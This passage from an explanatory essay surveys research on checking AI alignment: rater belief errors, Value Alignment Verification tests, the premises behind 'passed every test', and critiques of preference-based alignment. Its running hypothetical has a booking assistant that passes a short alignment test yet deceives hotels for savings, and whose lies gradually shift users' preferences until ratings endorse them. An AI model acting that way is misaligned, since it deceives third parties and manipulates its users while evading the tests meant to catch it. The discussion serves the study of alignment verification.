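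Lang and Forré illustrate this with computer code that has four relevant features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. A rater sees several programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater believes that no program has a security flaw, the ratings are consistent with any value the rater might place on security flaws, including a positive one. This is the same problem as with the honest bookings, except that here the rater's belief doesn't vary, rather than the action.

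The remedy is to add a program whose flaw the rater notices. Suppose other ratings have shown that valid code is worth 1 point, and the rater gives 1 to the valid program with the hidden flaw and −3 to the valid program with the obvious flaw. A developer who knows which flaw the rater noticed can infer that a flaw is worth −4 and correct the first program's score to −3. If the developer ignores the rater's beliefs, the two programs have identical features, so the developer averages their scores to −1 and concludes that a flaw is worth only −2.

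It is hard to know what the rater believed, because someone or something must find a flaw before the developer can know that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace an exact model of the rater's beliefs if it can represent every combination of true scores and ratings that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. The added flexibility can create ambiguity, though, and removing it may take more varied ratings. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

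### A short test for alignment

Checking an objective can take far fewer questions than learning it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the task to a driving test. They look for the shortest test that every aligned system passes and every misaligned system fails, within chosen error rates. A system is ε-aligned if in every situation

best achievable value − value the system achieves ≤ ε

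where the human's true reward determines both values. If the best booking is worth 3 and the assistant picks one worth 2, it is aligned for ε = 1 but not for ε = 0.5. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

The system doesn't need the human's exact reward function to be aligned. Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as all reward functions whose every best policy is also best for the human. Suppose the assistant chooses among the bookings (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (5,1), and scores them by a·m + b·d, where m is savings and d is deception. For the user, with weights of 1 and −4, the best booking is (3,0). The assistant will choose it too if

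- 3a is greater than 2a and greater than a, which both mean that a is positive
- 3a is greater than 5a + b, which means that b is less than −2a.

It is therefore enough to check that the assistant prefers (3,0) to both (2,0) and (5,1). An assistant with weights of 1 and −3 passes, even though its weight on deception is wrong. The preferences have to be strict, because an assistant that values everything at zero is indifferent between all bookings and might choose any of them.

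The same reasoning works with more features and situations. Each pair of a right and a wrong action places one linear condition on the weights. A large environment produces many conditions, but most repeat or follow from others, and linear programming removes the redundant ones. The remaining conditions form one short test for any system, however it was trained.

In one of the researchers' examples, a system in a small grid gains 50 points at a green goal, loses 1 on each white square and loses 50 in water. To check whether the system is aligned, it is enough to ask whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. In random grids, tests made of such preference questions classified every system correctly. Tests of what a system would do in selected situations were nearly as accurate but sometimes passed a misaligned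 system.

A harder experiment used a driving simulator and gave the test no access to the human's reward function. The researchers used the human's answers to questions about pairs of routes to build a test for other systems. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the human had answered. However, the researchers counted a system as aligned if it agreed with the human on a much longer list of similar questions, so the result shows only that a short test can stand in for a long one. In a pilot study where the researchers supplied the preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. They decided which reward functions were aligned by looking at one route for each, a procedure they call unjustified.

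### What the test assumes

The guarantee for exact tests depends on three assumptions. The system must be rational, meaning it always takes an action that is best under some reward function. The system and the human must use the same features. Both of their reward functions must be weighted sums of those features, although the features can be as complicated as the outputs of a neural network.

Unless a tester assumes that a system is rational, watching what it does can never prove exact alignment. Brown and colleagues show this with a system that acts at random, which could by chance choose correctly every time the tester looks. Likewise, a system that makes the right choice in some situation 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks of that situation.

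If the system is rational and the tester can build environments, two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in any environment with the same situations and rewards. Brown and colleagues put the human's rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best. In each test environment, the system can stay where it is or gamble between the best and worst situations. Suppose the human rates a situation at 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.05. In one environment, the gamble leads to the best situation with probability 0.65, and the system should stay. In the other, the probability is 0.75, and the system should gamble. If it does both, its value for that situation lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

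Testing in only two environments can still require a lot of data, because the tester needs the system's choice in every situation in both. A million situations would require about two million choices. The tester also has to know the human's reward for every situation, and developers collect ratings because they don't know that reward.

### From passing every test to being aligned

People may conclude that a system is aligned because it passed every test. The table sets out the premises that this conclusion needs.

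| Premise | What supports it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The answers marked correct are what people want | The tester knows the true reward, or raters understood what they judged | The test passes systems that share the raters' mistakes |
| The system acts on the objective that its answers express | Rationality, both during the test and afterwards | Good answers don't predict good behaviour |
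| That objective is a weighted sum of the features in the test | Shared features and a linear reward | The system may put any weight on an unlisted feature, such as the user's privacy |
| Only aligned objectives give all the right answers | The questions include every condition that doesn't follow from the others | A misaligned objective passes, as b = 0 would if every question were about honest bookings |
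| The test covers the environment where people will use the system | The environment stays the same, or the tester has checked a wider range | The assistant with weights of 1 and −3 passes, then deceives a hotel to save 6.5 units |

In the last row, the assistant scores the deceptive booking (6.5, 1) at 3.5, while the user values it at 2.5. Both put the honest booking (3, 0) at 3.

Value Alignment Verification proves the fourth premise if the others are true. For a language model, the second and third premises are the hardest to defend, because nobody has a complete list of the features that affect its behaviour or knows that a single reward function explains that behaviour.

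Random testing supports a weaker conclusion with fewer assumptions. If raters find no failure in 1,000 randomly drawn actions, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This bound requires no assumption about rationality or features, but it holds only if the requests and the policy stay the same and the raters recognise failures. Ruling out a deception rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 actions without a failure.

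### Are preferences the right basis?

All of these results judge correctness against the human's reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that standard for general-purpose systems. On their view, ratings could be complete, consistent and perfectly fitted and still be the wrong basis for an objective.

One of their objections is that a preference records which option someone finds better, but not why. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and health. Without those reasons, a developer can't tell how a person would want a preference to extend to new cases. For example, a user may have chosen (3,0) over (2,0) because it saved money honestly, but the data wouldn't show that honesty mattered.

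They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without considering them equal. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option, such as an extra $100, doesn't make them prefer it. A reward function can't represent this, because if two options have the same score, any improvement to one gives it the higher score.

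Finally, preferences change, and an AI system can help change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. Suppose that after a year with the booking assistant, users have grown used to its lies, and their weight on deception has moved from −4 to −1. The deceptive action (5,1) is now worth 4 to them and the honest action (3,0) is worth 3, so new ratings would confirm that the assistant is doing what its users want.

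Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. But according to a research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely used systems still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values.

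A defender of ratings can reply that the critique applies more to what raters are asked than to whether they should be asked. Raters can judge whether a reply is honest, or what a good assistant would do, instead of which reply they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many raters already make such judgements, for example about how well a reply follows instructions. They also accept that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks, such as travel planning, in which people readily trade one value against another. Any agreed standard, like other written specifications, would still need checking against people's judgements of cases.

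The reply works well for a booking assistant with a limited task. It is less convincing for an assistant that advises someone for years, because the assistant can influence the person's judgements about what is honest or helpful, just as it can influence their preferences. A developer could check for such drift by asking people who have never used the assistant to rate the same actions. If their ratings differed from the users', someone would still have to decide whether the users had learned something or had merely got used to the assistant, because the ratings alone wouldn't show which.
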